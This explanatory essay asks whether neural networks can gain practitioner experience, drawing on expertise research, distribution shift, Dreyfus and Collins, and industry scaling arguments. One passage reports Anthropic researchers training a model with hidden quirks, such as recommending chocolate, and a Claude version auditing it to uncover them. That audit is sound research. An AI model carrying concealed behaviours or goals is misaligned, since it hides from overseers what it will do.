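# Can deep-learning systems acquire the experience of human practitioners?

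## What human experience consists of, and how a model is trained

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Deep-learning systems now read medical scans, drive cars and write software, all work that people learn over years of practice. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can acquire practitioner experience, which is the judgement that a person builds through varied work with feedback, much of which the person cannot put into words.

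A junior doctor spends the first years after graduation on the wards, where patients arrive in no particular order. One has a chest infection. The next is confused, and the doctor finds the cause in the drug chart. The doctor often learns within days whether a first guess was right, and each patient may change how the doctor examines the next. By contrast, to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, developers might collect 100,000 chest scans, label each one "pneumonia" or "clear", and adjust the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. They usually fix the weights before putting the model to use, so it doesn't learn from the new scans it classifies.

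### What practitioners learn

Much of what the doctor gains is a stock of patterns. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, call these mental patterns "illness scripts", which link a disease to its causes, risk factors and usual signs. In their example, a young woman clutches the left side of her head and tells her physician that the headache started slowly. The physician immediately thinks of the migraine script and expects severe, pulsing pain and sensitivity to light. A fever would not fit that script, so the physician would also consider the script for brain abscess and begin a slower, more deliberate search. Afterwards, the details of the case become part of the physician's scripts. The essay presents this theory for medical teachers and reports no new experiment.

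In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on another board. In middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

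Chase and Simon argued that the master, who did not have a better memory in general, saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a unit. The players' timing supported this. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to stand side by side, defend one another or share a colour. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last at rates much closer to chance.

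The random-board result came from only three players, and later work has weakened it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, gathered 55 experiments in chess, music, programming and other fields. In 49 of them, experts still recalled shuffled material better than novices did. The correlation between expertise and recall was a moderate 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. They attribute the advantage to a few familiar chunks that survive the shuffling by chance. This is consistent with the original theory, since the expert's advantage shrinks as the familiar structure disappears, although it seldom reaches zero.

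When does this kind of recognition deserve trust? Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to the question from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions worked. They agreed on two conditions:

- The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can notice and what happens next.
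- The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses there could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. By asking them about specific incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because the events are too complex to predict, however long the forecaster practises. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without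 washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

### Where human expertise stops

Kahneman and Klein regard "fractionated expertise", skill in some of a profession's tasks but not in others, as the rule among experienced professionals. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions that show real expertise and among those that perform poorly.

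Research on medical training supports this. *Clinical Reasoning*, a review of how schools teach and assess diagnosis, concludes that success with a problem in one discipline is a poor predictor of success in another, and that performance varies even between cases with the same diagnosis. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a method for presenting cases, puts the typical correlation between a doctor's results on different cases at only 0.1 to 0.3. Experienced physicians also seem to use the same method as students. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, both groups form a few early hypotheses and then test them, but the experts' hypotheses are better. Similarly, chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones.

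Years of practice can produce great skill with little flexibility. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts, who carry out a procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why it works and can change it when circumstances change. An amateur gardener may raise flowers successfully for years in a greenhouse with automatic heating and humidity control and never learn what the plants need. A traditional farmer, who has to adjust to a different season every year, gradually builds a rough model of how crops grow and can use it when the weather is unusual or a disease appears. Routine skill can also be very narrow. The best abacus experts could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory span for letters or names of fruit was the ordinary seven or so.

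Hatano and Inagaki speculate, on what they admit is scanty evidence, that three things favour adaptive expertise: natural variation in the work, freedom to experiment without much at stake, and colleagues who value understanding over speed. One of their own experiments gives some indirect support for the role of stakes. Students who expected an evaluation spent longer translating a letter and consulted dictionaries more often, but worked out less of its implied meaning.

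This affects what counts as a fair comparison between AI systems and professionals. An AI system that does one task well and a closely related task badly has a fault that many professionals share. Professionals are also easy to outperform in some settings. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans in eight, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. Experts at their best can still notice when a case fits no familiar category. Their confidence is a poorer guide, because people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones.

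Kahneman and Klein set several conditions for using such rules, one of which is that changing circumstances are unlikely to make the rule obsolete. This condition also matters for neural networks, as the mathematics of training shows.

### What minimising average loss guarantees

Training starts with a set of examples, each an input *x* paired with a correct answer *y*. The model *f* turns the input into an output, *f*(*x*). A loss function *L* then measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The quantity it is driving down is the average loss over the *n* training examples:

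**average training loss = (1/*n*) × [ *L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) ]**

Users care about the average loss over the cases that the model will handle in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the assumption that connects this average to the average training loss: the training examples must come from the same probability distribution as the cases in use. If they do, and if there are enough of them for a model of that flexibility, the two averages will be close, and a low training loss means good performance in use. If the distributions differ, a low training loss does not guarantee good performance, because the formula contains only the training examples. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they call good performance under conditions that the training data did not represent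 out-of-distribution generalisation.

In a covariate shift, one of the two main types of distribution shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose that 90% of the scans at the training hospital are sharp and 10% are blurred, and that the classifier gets 2% of sharp scans and 30% of blurred ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A second hospital relies on portable machines, and 70% of its scans are blurred. The same classifier's error rate there is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.6%, although the correct answer for any given scan has not changed. Training put little weight on blurred scans because they were rare at the first hospital. Halving the error on them would have lowered the overall error rate there by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points at the second hospital.

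In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct label changes. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 scans with a certain cloudy patch come from patients with pneumonia. A classifier that labels every such scan "pneumonia" makes 100 mistakes per 1,000. Then another lung disease that produces the same patch spreads, and only 400 of the next 1,000 such scans come from patients with pneumonia. The classifier now makes 600 mistakes, although the scans look the same as before. Training it on more scans from before the outbreak would not reduce these mistakes.

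A shift in the data removes the guarantee, but the size and direction of its effect on performance depend on the case. Tamang and colleagues go further than the mathematics supports when they write that a model trained to minimise average loss will perform poorly on shifted data. If the second hospital had produced only sharp scans, the classifier's error rate would have fallen to 2%. A shift is especially harmful when a model has relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

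Theorists have tried to recover some guarantee of accuracy when conditions change. They usually show that the error under new conditions is no greater than the error under the old ones, plus measures of the change in inputs and the change in the relation between inputs and right answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the last term breaks down when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, where the training data don't determine the right answer. The neonatal nurses' cues are an example, since a model trained only on adult patients would have no evidence that some signs of infection reverse in newborns.

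Chen and Xia repair the theory by pairing old inputs with new ones, mostly near neighbours, and comparing the correct answers within each pair. Their bound applies when the model's output and its loss change gradually as the input changes. But calculating the bound requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which a developer lacks when a system first encounters those conditions.

### How developers train a general model

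The scan classifier learns one task from one kind of data. The language models behind today's AI assistants are trained in several stages, and the first is far broader.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. This is the average-loss formula again, with the negative of that logarithm as the loss. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The resulting model predicts text but is not yet an assistant. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text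 tend to come in series.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make an assistant, they use instructions paired with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining. Developers often also train the model on people's preferences between rival answers. They can also fine-tune a model to score well on one specified task or a small set of tasks, which is called narrow task training.

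In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers chose this method because a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in their training set. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning for another language model. The first three consisted almost entirely of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, puzzles and code, and a short final stage dealt with chat.

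Tasks of this kind satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well because the cues are valid, practice is plentiful, and feedback is immediate and clear. Feedback is worse on a hospital ward, where the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never. Developers are therefore concentrating this form of practice where skill is easiest to build, and skill in checkable tasks may not carry over to work for which nobody can write a check.

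**In-context learning.** A trained model can still adapt to information in its current input without any change to its weights. If an accountant pastes in ten invoices with the correct codes, the model can often code the eleventh in the same way. The adaptation lasts only while the examples remain in the input, so a new session starts without it unless the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and stores its notes) supplies the examples again. Developers could instead update the weights after each job, but new training can erase old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

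### Three questions and four views

Arguments about whether AI can match an experienced professional often confuse three questions: how broad a system's abilities are, how well it handles the unfamiliar, and whether it improves with work. A person or a machine can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Hatano and Inagaki's farmer knows only a few crops but copes with an unusual season. The greenhouse gardener has improved through years of repetition but might still lose the flowers if the thermostat broke. A language model may cover more medicine, law and engineering than any one person, but if its weights are fixed and it stores no notes, it does not improve from one job to the next.

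Four views compete. Philosophers in the tradition of Hubert Dreyfus, who described the stages of skill, hold that practical experience requires a body and a stake in the world. Others believe that broad enough training can supply the experience, because practitioners have recorded so much of what they know in text and other data. Advocates of continual learning, in which a system improves through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities, argue that a system must learn from its own work. Some engineers and researchers think that dependable AI does not need human-style experience, provided that its makers can establish by other means that it performs well enough for the job.

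## The view that practical experience requires a body and a stake in the world

The argument that practical experience requires a body and a stake in the world begins with skills that people have but cannot explain. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that he could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance. He later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

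Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist has what he calls focal awareness of the road, and subsidiary awareness of the many small sensations of tilt and pressure she relies on. He argues that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A cyclist who concentrates wholly on one sensation therefore loses its meaning, which was its contribution to staying upright. Still, careful questioning did bring out many of the neonatal nurses' cues, so this limit is not absolute.

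### From novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how a learner reaches the point where explanation fails. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, follows a driver through five stages:

1. The novice follows rules about things that anyone can observe, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. On a hill, or with a heavy load, this rule can stall the car.
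2. The advanced beginner also uses cues learned from examples, changing up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. No list of features captures those sounds.
3. The competent driver notices more than anyone can handle at once and has to choose what matters. On a curved exit from a motorway, that means watching the speed and ignoring the gears, then working out whether to ease off or brake.
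4. The proficient driver, nearing a bend in the rain, feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. The expert feels the same thing and slows by the right amount, without comparing alternatives.

The stake in the outcome becomes important at the third stage. The competent driver has no rule for deciding what to treat as important, so he feels responsible for the choice, relieved if the car gets round the bend and shaken if it skids. Dreyfus thinks these feelings strengthen good choices and inhibit bad ones until the driver no longer needs the rules. He cites Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses who resisted emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. A computer has no such involvement. Dreyfus repeats a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland about chess machines, which often win but "do not give a damn" whether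 they do.

The evidence for the fifth stage is thin. In the brothers' own experiment, the international chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that one very strong player could manage without deliberate calculation, but Dreyfus makes the much broader claim that an expert normally "does not even think". Studies of physicians count against that claim, because experienced doctors seem to form and test hypotheses much as students do. Hatano and Inagaki's suggestion that people become more adaptable when little is at stake is also hard to reconcile with the claim that learners must feel their mistakes deeply.

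### Why a list of facts is not enough

When Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, most researchers were trying to program intelligence as facts and rules. The most ambitious later attempt was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down the millions of things everyone takes for granted. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, objected that a store of facts does not determine which of them matter at a given moment. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond to what is relevant when that depends on context.

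According to Dreyfus, people know what to notice in a familiar kind of room through a skill they built up by crawling and walking around many rooms, not by searching a list of facts. What stands out depends on what they are doing, so they ignore the dust unless they are cleaners, and the windows unless it is hot. A program with a list of facts would have to classify the situation before it could pick the relevant ones, but it would need relevant past cases to classify the situation. Adding facts would also lengthen the program's search, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find it easier to recall what matters.

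Dreyfus illustrates the problem with a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces a batter with one who has a lower average, and the replacement hits a home run. The owner complains that the manager ignored the computer. The manager answers that the replacement hits better in day games, and the owner replies that the replacement hits worse against left-handed pitchers, like the one they faced. Dreyfus concludes that only experience lets a manager see which facts are relevant.

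The example is weaker than it looks, because a single home run does not show that the manager chose well, and a statistical model could combine the time of day, the pitcher and the overall average into one estimate. Dreyfus answered that a feature may matter only in combination with others, and that the number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to gather statistics on them all. This is a serious objection to a program that keeps a separate tally for each combination. Neural networks instead adjust shared weights, so training on one combination can affect their response to another.

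### What counts as similar

The Dreyfuses recognised that much of their case against rules did not apply to neural networks, and they raised a different objection. A useful network must generalise, giving the same output for new inputs of the same type. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they asked what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps are 2, 4 and 6. The three numbers fit both rules, but most people share a sense of which answer is natural.

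Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, noted that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine a network's many weights. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on every training case but completely different answers on a new one. Designers can rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the network's intelligence is then only that of its designers, and that it cannot adapt to a context they did not foresee. They argued that to learn from its own experience as people do, a network would have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be hurt.

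They illustrated the danger with a story in which the US Army trained a network to detect tanks among trees, using photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The brothers called the story a legend in their article, but Hubert Dreyfus told it as fact in his book of the same year.

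The tank story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares many versions and finds that they contradict one another. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and in one version the two rolls of film were developed differently. The closest real project dates from the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure, and Kanal said the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

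The computer scientist Ed Fredkin gave another origin for the tank story in an email quoted in the online discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. He remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, where he suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If he is right, people who retold the story later presented his suggestion as an experimental result.

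The Dreyfuses' logical point does not depend on the tank story, because a finite set of examples never rules out every wrong generalisation. But it does not follow that the remedy is a shared body and upbringing. Researchers could photograph tanks in all weathers, so that brightness no longer predicted the answer. More varied data can therefore prevent some wrong generalisations, although other misleading cues may remain.

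The Dreyfuses also suggested a less demanding route. Experts who have seen different cases still tend to agree, which the brothers attributed to similar early lessons shaping their brains in similar ways. A network might likewise need to grasp a field's concepts before it learned from cases. Pretraining on textbooks and other writing now gives models roughly this kind of start, though the brothers doubted that anything short of real-world experience could supply rich enough concepts.

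### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologist Harry Collins puts more weight on society than on the individual body. He distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which You On AI's *Harry Collins* traces to his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they keep it secret or do not realise that a newcomer lacks it.
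- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. People cannot ride by following equations, but a machine might.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling through city traffic requires it, because riders must know what local drivers expect of one another.

According to Collins, collective knowledge is the only kind that poses an obstacle in principle for machines. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) contrast a salute with a greeting. Repeating the movement is enough to reproduce a salute, but a greeting has to change with the occasion, and the same gesture in the wrong company may come across as a joke or an insult.

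Collins's concept of interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without practising it, counts against the strictest claims about the need for a body. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without such a body. He tried this himself after years among gravitational-wave physicists. According to the blog post *Faking versus making*, he and a physicist answered the same questions without looking anything up, and most of the judges failed to identify Collins as the sociologist.

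His distinction offers one way to interpret a case that troubled Hubert Dreyfus. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but gained common sense from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, a body that moved through the world, and long practice in dealing with people. On Collins's account, conversation could have supplied much of what her body did not. A language model has even less to learn from than Madeleine did, since it has no body and learns mostly from what people wrote for one another.

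Collins sees this as a serious lack. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society, and that this is why ChatGPT produces fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins and Thorne develop the point with an earlier study, in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's professional-looking paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and declined to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and because the same few people kept citing one another. Collins and Thorne conclude that such judgements rest largely on talk within closed groups of experts, which language models "cannot or do not currently access".

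If models only lack access to practitioners' discussions, rather than being unable to learn from them, developers could supply recordings of meetings and seminars. Several of the physicists' reasons were also facts about publications and citations, which a model could look up. The argument is stronger where a judgement depends on a field's unwritten sense of what is worth spending time on, because that sense changes as members talk, and no recording of those conversations is complete.

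Their other evidence comes from puzzles. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately simple variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing doors on a game show, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new human writing about the variant or to corrections made by hand, not to better reasoning. They then wrote a new variant, on which models and people gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way. But better reasoning would also produce that improvement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test later models on variants that nobody had yet discussed.

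### Which premises survive

Tacit knowledge is an obstacle for a programmer who has to write the rules down, but not necessarily for a network, which can learn from examples or results that nobody has explained. In two early cases from Hubert Dreyfus's own book, NETtalk learned to read text aloud from examples of correct pronunciation, and a backgammon program reached the level of a good tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus took NETtalk as evidence that skill does not require a theory of the field. So he accepted that networks could acquire some unwritten skills, and doubted only how far this would go.

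Dreyfus underestimated how far networks would get without a body. He discussed Lenat's example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", and variants in which she smashes "it" or presses her nose against "it". He argued that readers seem to work out what "it" means by imagining the scene, which draws on feelings and bodily skill. Language models now resolve such pronouns routinely. Their training text does come from people with bodies, as Collins would point out, but the model evidently doesn't need one for this task. The Dreyfuses had allowed in 1992 that networks might master chess, where biological needs play little part. Physical work requires a machine that can move and sense, but that doesn't make a human body necessary. Experiments with general models that control robots bear on how much physical practice such a machine needs.

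In Stuart Dreyfus's account, learners need to care about the outcome because emotion strengthens the choices that worked. Reinforcement learning also makes successful choices more likely, but the system doesn't need to feel anything. Benner's study of nurses shows at most what human trainees need. Hubert Dreyfus made the better argument that someone has to specify the reward. The rules of a game define winning, but no simple rule defines success in dealing with people, who judge how they are doing by their own needs and emotions. Training on people's preferences between answers is a partial substitute, but it cannot cover everything a conscientious doctor might care about, such as an odd test result that no one else would ever check. The premise that expertise requires caring therefore supports only a prediction that AI systems will be weakest where nobody has managed to specify what good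 work is.

**Membership of a group.** Of the three, this seems the most likely to matter for performance, because in some work the right answer depends on what colleagues or clients currently expect. But Collins's success with the physicists suggests that long exposure to a group's conversation can provide much of this knowledge, even without taking part in its work. Collins and Thorne also concede that some sciences, such as molecular biology, have so little disagreement about methods that research consists of solving well-defined puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions there.

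A defender of the original view could grant all this and say that a machine still would not understand what it was doing. Haugeland's remark is best read as a point about understanding, since a chess machine can win without caring whether it does. Understanding would matter for performance if a system without it had only a store of separate responses, and nothing to draw on when a new case matched none of them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a reason to doubt that language models are limited in this way. She argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is responsible for all the behaviour that fits the rule, rather than a separate state for each case. This definition is narrower than Polanyi's idea, and a model could meet it for grammar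 or geography without having a nurse's feel for a sick baby.

On the other side, *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of these models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. Three of the 13 are failures of reflexivity, which in Collins and Thorne's work means assessing one's own expertise before making a claim. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that human experts share this weakness. The paper gives an example of each kind of failure but does not measure how often any occurs.

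Hubert Dreyfus wrote that a network trained on chosen examples cannot recognise when what it has learned no longer applies, so people have to notice the failure and retrain it. This is one of his objections that does not depend on a claim about bodies or feelings. His example was the 1973 oil crisis, when even the human trainers might not have known the new right answers. He wanted a system that would learn from its surroundings and change its own responses as those surroundings changed.

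## The view that broad enough training supplies the experience

Many researchers at the leading AI companies think a system can cope with new circumstances without a human body, and largely without further changes to its weights. In their view, pretraining gives a model the knowledge practitioners have written down. Reinforcement learning on thousands of varied tasks then gives it general working habits, such as exploring, checking and recovering from mistakes. The model learns whatever is particular to one job through in-context learning.

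The breadth of pretraining is the easiest part of this view to defend. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B language model on 15 trillion tokens, according to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in a July 2025 interview that a person hears roughly 100 million words in a lifetime (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). By those figures, Llama's training text amounts to more than 100,000 lifetimes of listening. The text includes case reports, court judgments and engineers' accounts of what went wrong.

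Someone who only reads case reports never chooses a treatment and sees the result. Developers use reinforcement learning to supply that kind of practice.

### Why variety matters

Amodei bases his argument for varied practice on the early history of language models. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that GPT-1 had learned from about a billion words of literary text. Getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages, collected through links on Reddit, and it began to generalise. Amodei thinks that reinforcement learning is following the same course, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said the aim is to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, rather than to teach it every skill.

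Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, made a similar comparison when he spoke to Patel in May 2025 in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. He said that at the time of GPT-2, models did much better on the tasks developers had fine-tuned them for, but by GPT-4, one general model could outperform smaller fine-tuned ones. In both comparisons, the later models were also larger and used more computing power, so neither shows how much variety contributed by itself.

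Developers provide variety by building environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. One researcher said that tasks should draw on common skills, and one founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

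Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how much practice a model would need. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They think a developer would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work to use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. They propose to get many of these tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a specification, because a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. Training on such long tasks would reward a model for noticing and recovering from its own earlier mistakes. Barnett and colleagues work for a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

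Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken gave Patel an example of such habits carrying over to new work. Anthropic researchers had secretly trained a model to behave oddly in dozens of ways, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and challenged other teams to find what was wrong with it. A version of Claude, given the same instructions as the human teams and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity, also solved the problem. Claude noticed signs of a preference for chocolate and asked the model what to add to tomato soup, and the model suggested chocolate. Nobody had used reinforcement learning to train Claude for this job.

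The job combined programming, scientific reasoning and language, all of which Claude's training had covered extensively. It is good evidence that a model can put familiar skills together in a new way, but weaker evidence about work that needs unfamiliar skills. Bricken also said that backtracking, or giving up on one approach and trying another, emerged from training on harder tasks but was not yet generalising very well.

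### How slow training can produce fast learning

Suppose a model's input lists two houses in an unfamiliar town, one of 50 square metres for £200,000 and one of 80 for £290,000, followed by a third of 120 with no price. If every price is a fixed sum plus a fixed amount per square metre, the first two houses are enough to find the rule. The extra 30 square metres cost £90,000, or £3,000 each, which leaves a fixed sum of £50,000 and makes the third house worth £410,000. Amodei remembers watching an early language model do this from a bare list of sizes and prices, though not very well.

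A model that trains on one town can simply store the £3,000 in its weights. If it trains on thousands of towns with different rules, no single stored figure suits them all, and the model can lower its loss by working out each rule from the prices already in the input. Training now drives down an average over *K* tasks:

**average loss = (1/*K*) × [ loss on task 1, given examples of task 1 + … + loss on task *K*, given examples of task *K* ]**

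In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a model's weights change slowly over many tasks until they encode a procedure that can learn quickly within a single input. Ordinary text supplies such tasks without anyone designing them. Each document has its own subject, names and conventions, so the early paragraphs help a model predict the later ones.

A model trained on only ten towns, however, could memorise all ten rules and work out which town it was looking at. It would then fail on an eleventh. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied when transformers, the type of network behind most language models, memorise and when they generalise. They trained the networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where each symbol depends only on the one before. Whether a network memorised the chains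 or learned a method that worked on new ones depended on how many chains were in the set.

The switch from memorising to generalising is sharp. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that largely separate parts of the network learn the two solutions, and that the outcome depends on which part learns faster. They reject the explanation that the network runs out of room to memorise. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, which gives the general method time to develop. Near the threshold, training can produce either solution, and a network that has learned to adapt within its input can lose that ability with more training.

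These results support the claim that variety can produce a fast learner, at least for new tasks of the same type. For a model that has learned to learn, the guarantee from a low average loss applies to tasks instead of single cases, so the new tasks must come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the example, every town follows a straight-line rule, so the guarantee does not cover a town where prices depend on rumours about a new railway.

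Some work in control and robotics goes further. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) describes Newt, a single agent that trained on 200 control tasks across many kinds of body, then adapted quickly to unseen tasks. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, is encouraged by recent progress on robots that learn from examples in their input. A demonstration can show a robot exactly where the milk goes, which the instruction "put away the groceries" does not specify.

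### Who pays for the slow part

Models need trillions of words of training, far more than people need. Amodei admits that this is a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. A model starts with random weights and has to acquire everything, including what evolution has already built into a newborn's brain.

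Patel's essay makes this argument in economic terms. A model may be only a millionth as sample-efficient as a person during training, but its developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, whereas a hospital has to train each junior doctor separately. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a typical training task at $200 to $2,000, which would be a lot for one trainee's exercise but is very little for a skill that millions of customers will use.

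The saving is much smaller for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as which client dislikes phone calls. Defenders of the view rely on the model's input to supply this knowledge.

### Fitting six months of work into the input

New employees often take six months to become useful. If a model's input could hold everything such an employee reads and hears in that time, the model could begin each session with the same background without any change to its weights. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that nothing in machine learning prevents an input of 100 million words. In 2026 he called longer inputs an engineering problem and said that a million tokens "can be days of human learning". He thought that broad training and in-context learning might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but said he did not know for sure.

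Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as writing that if developers keep scaling their systems, the result will be "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Amodei also said in 2026 that Anthropic was working on models that learn on the job and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. But he doesn't think AI's impact depends on it. In 2025 he imagined ten million Nobel-level biologists who could not absorb any new textbook, and argued that they would still make many discoveries.

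Programming is Amodei's best example. A new engineer may need months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code at the start of a session. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what an engineer needs to know is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they do perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he cannot coach them as he would an employee. Amodei replied that a good enough model could study the old interviews, the edit history and viewers' comments, and ask the staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away.

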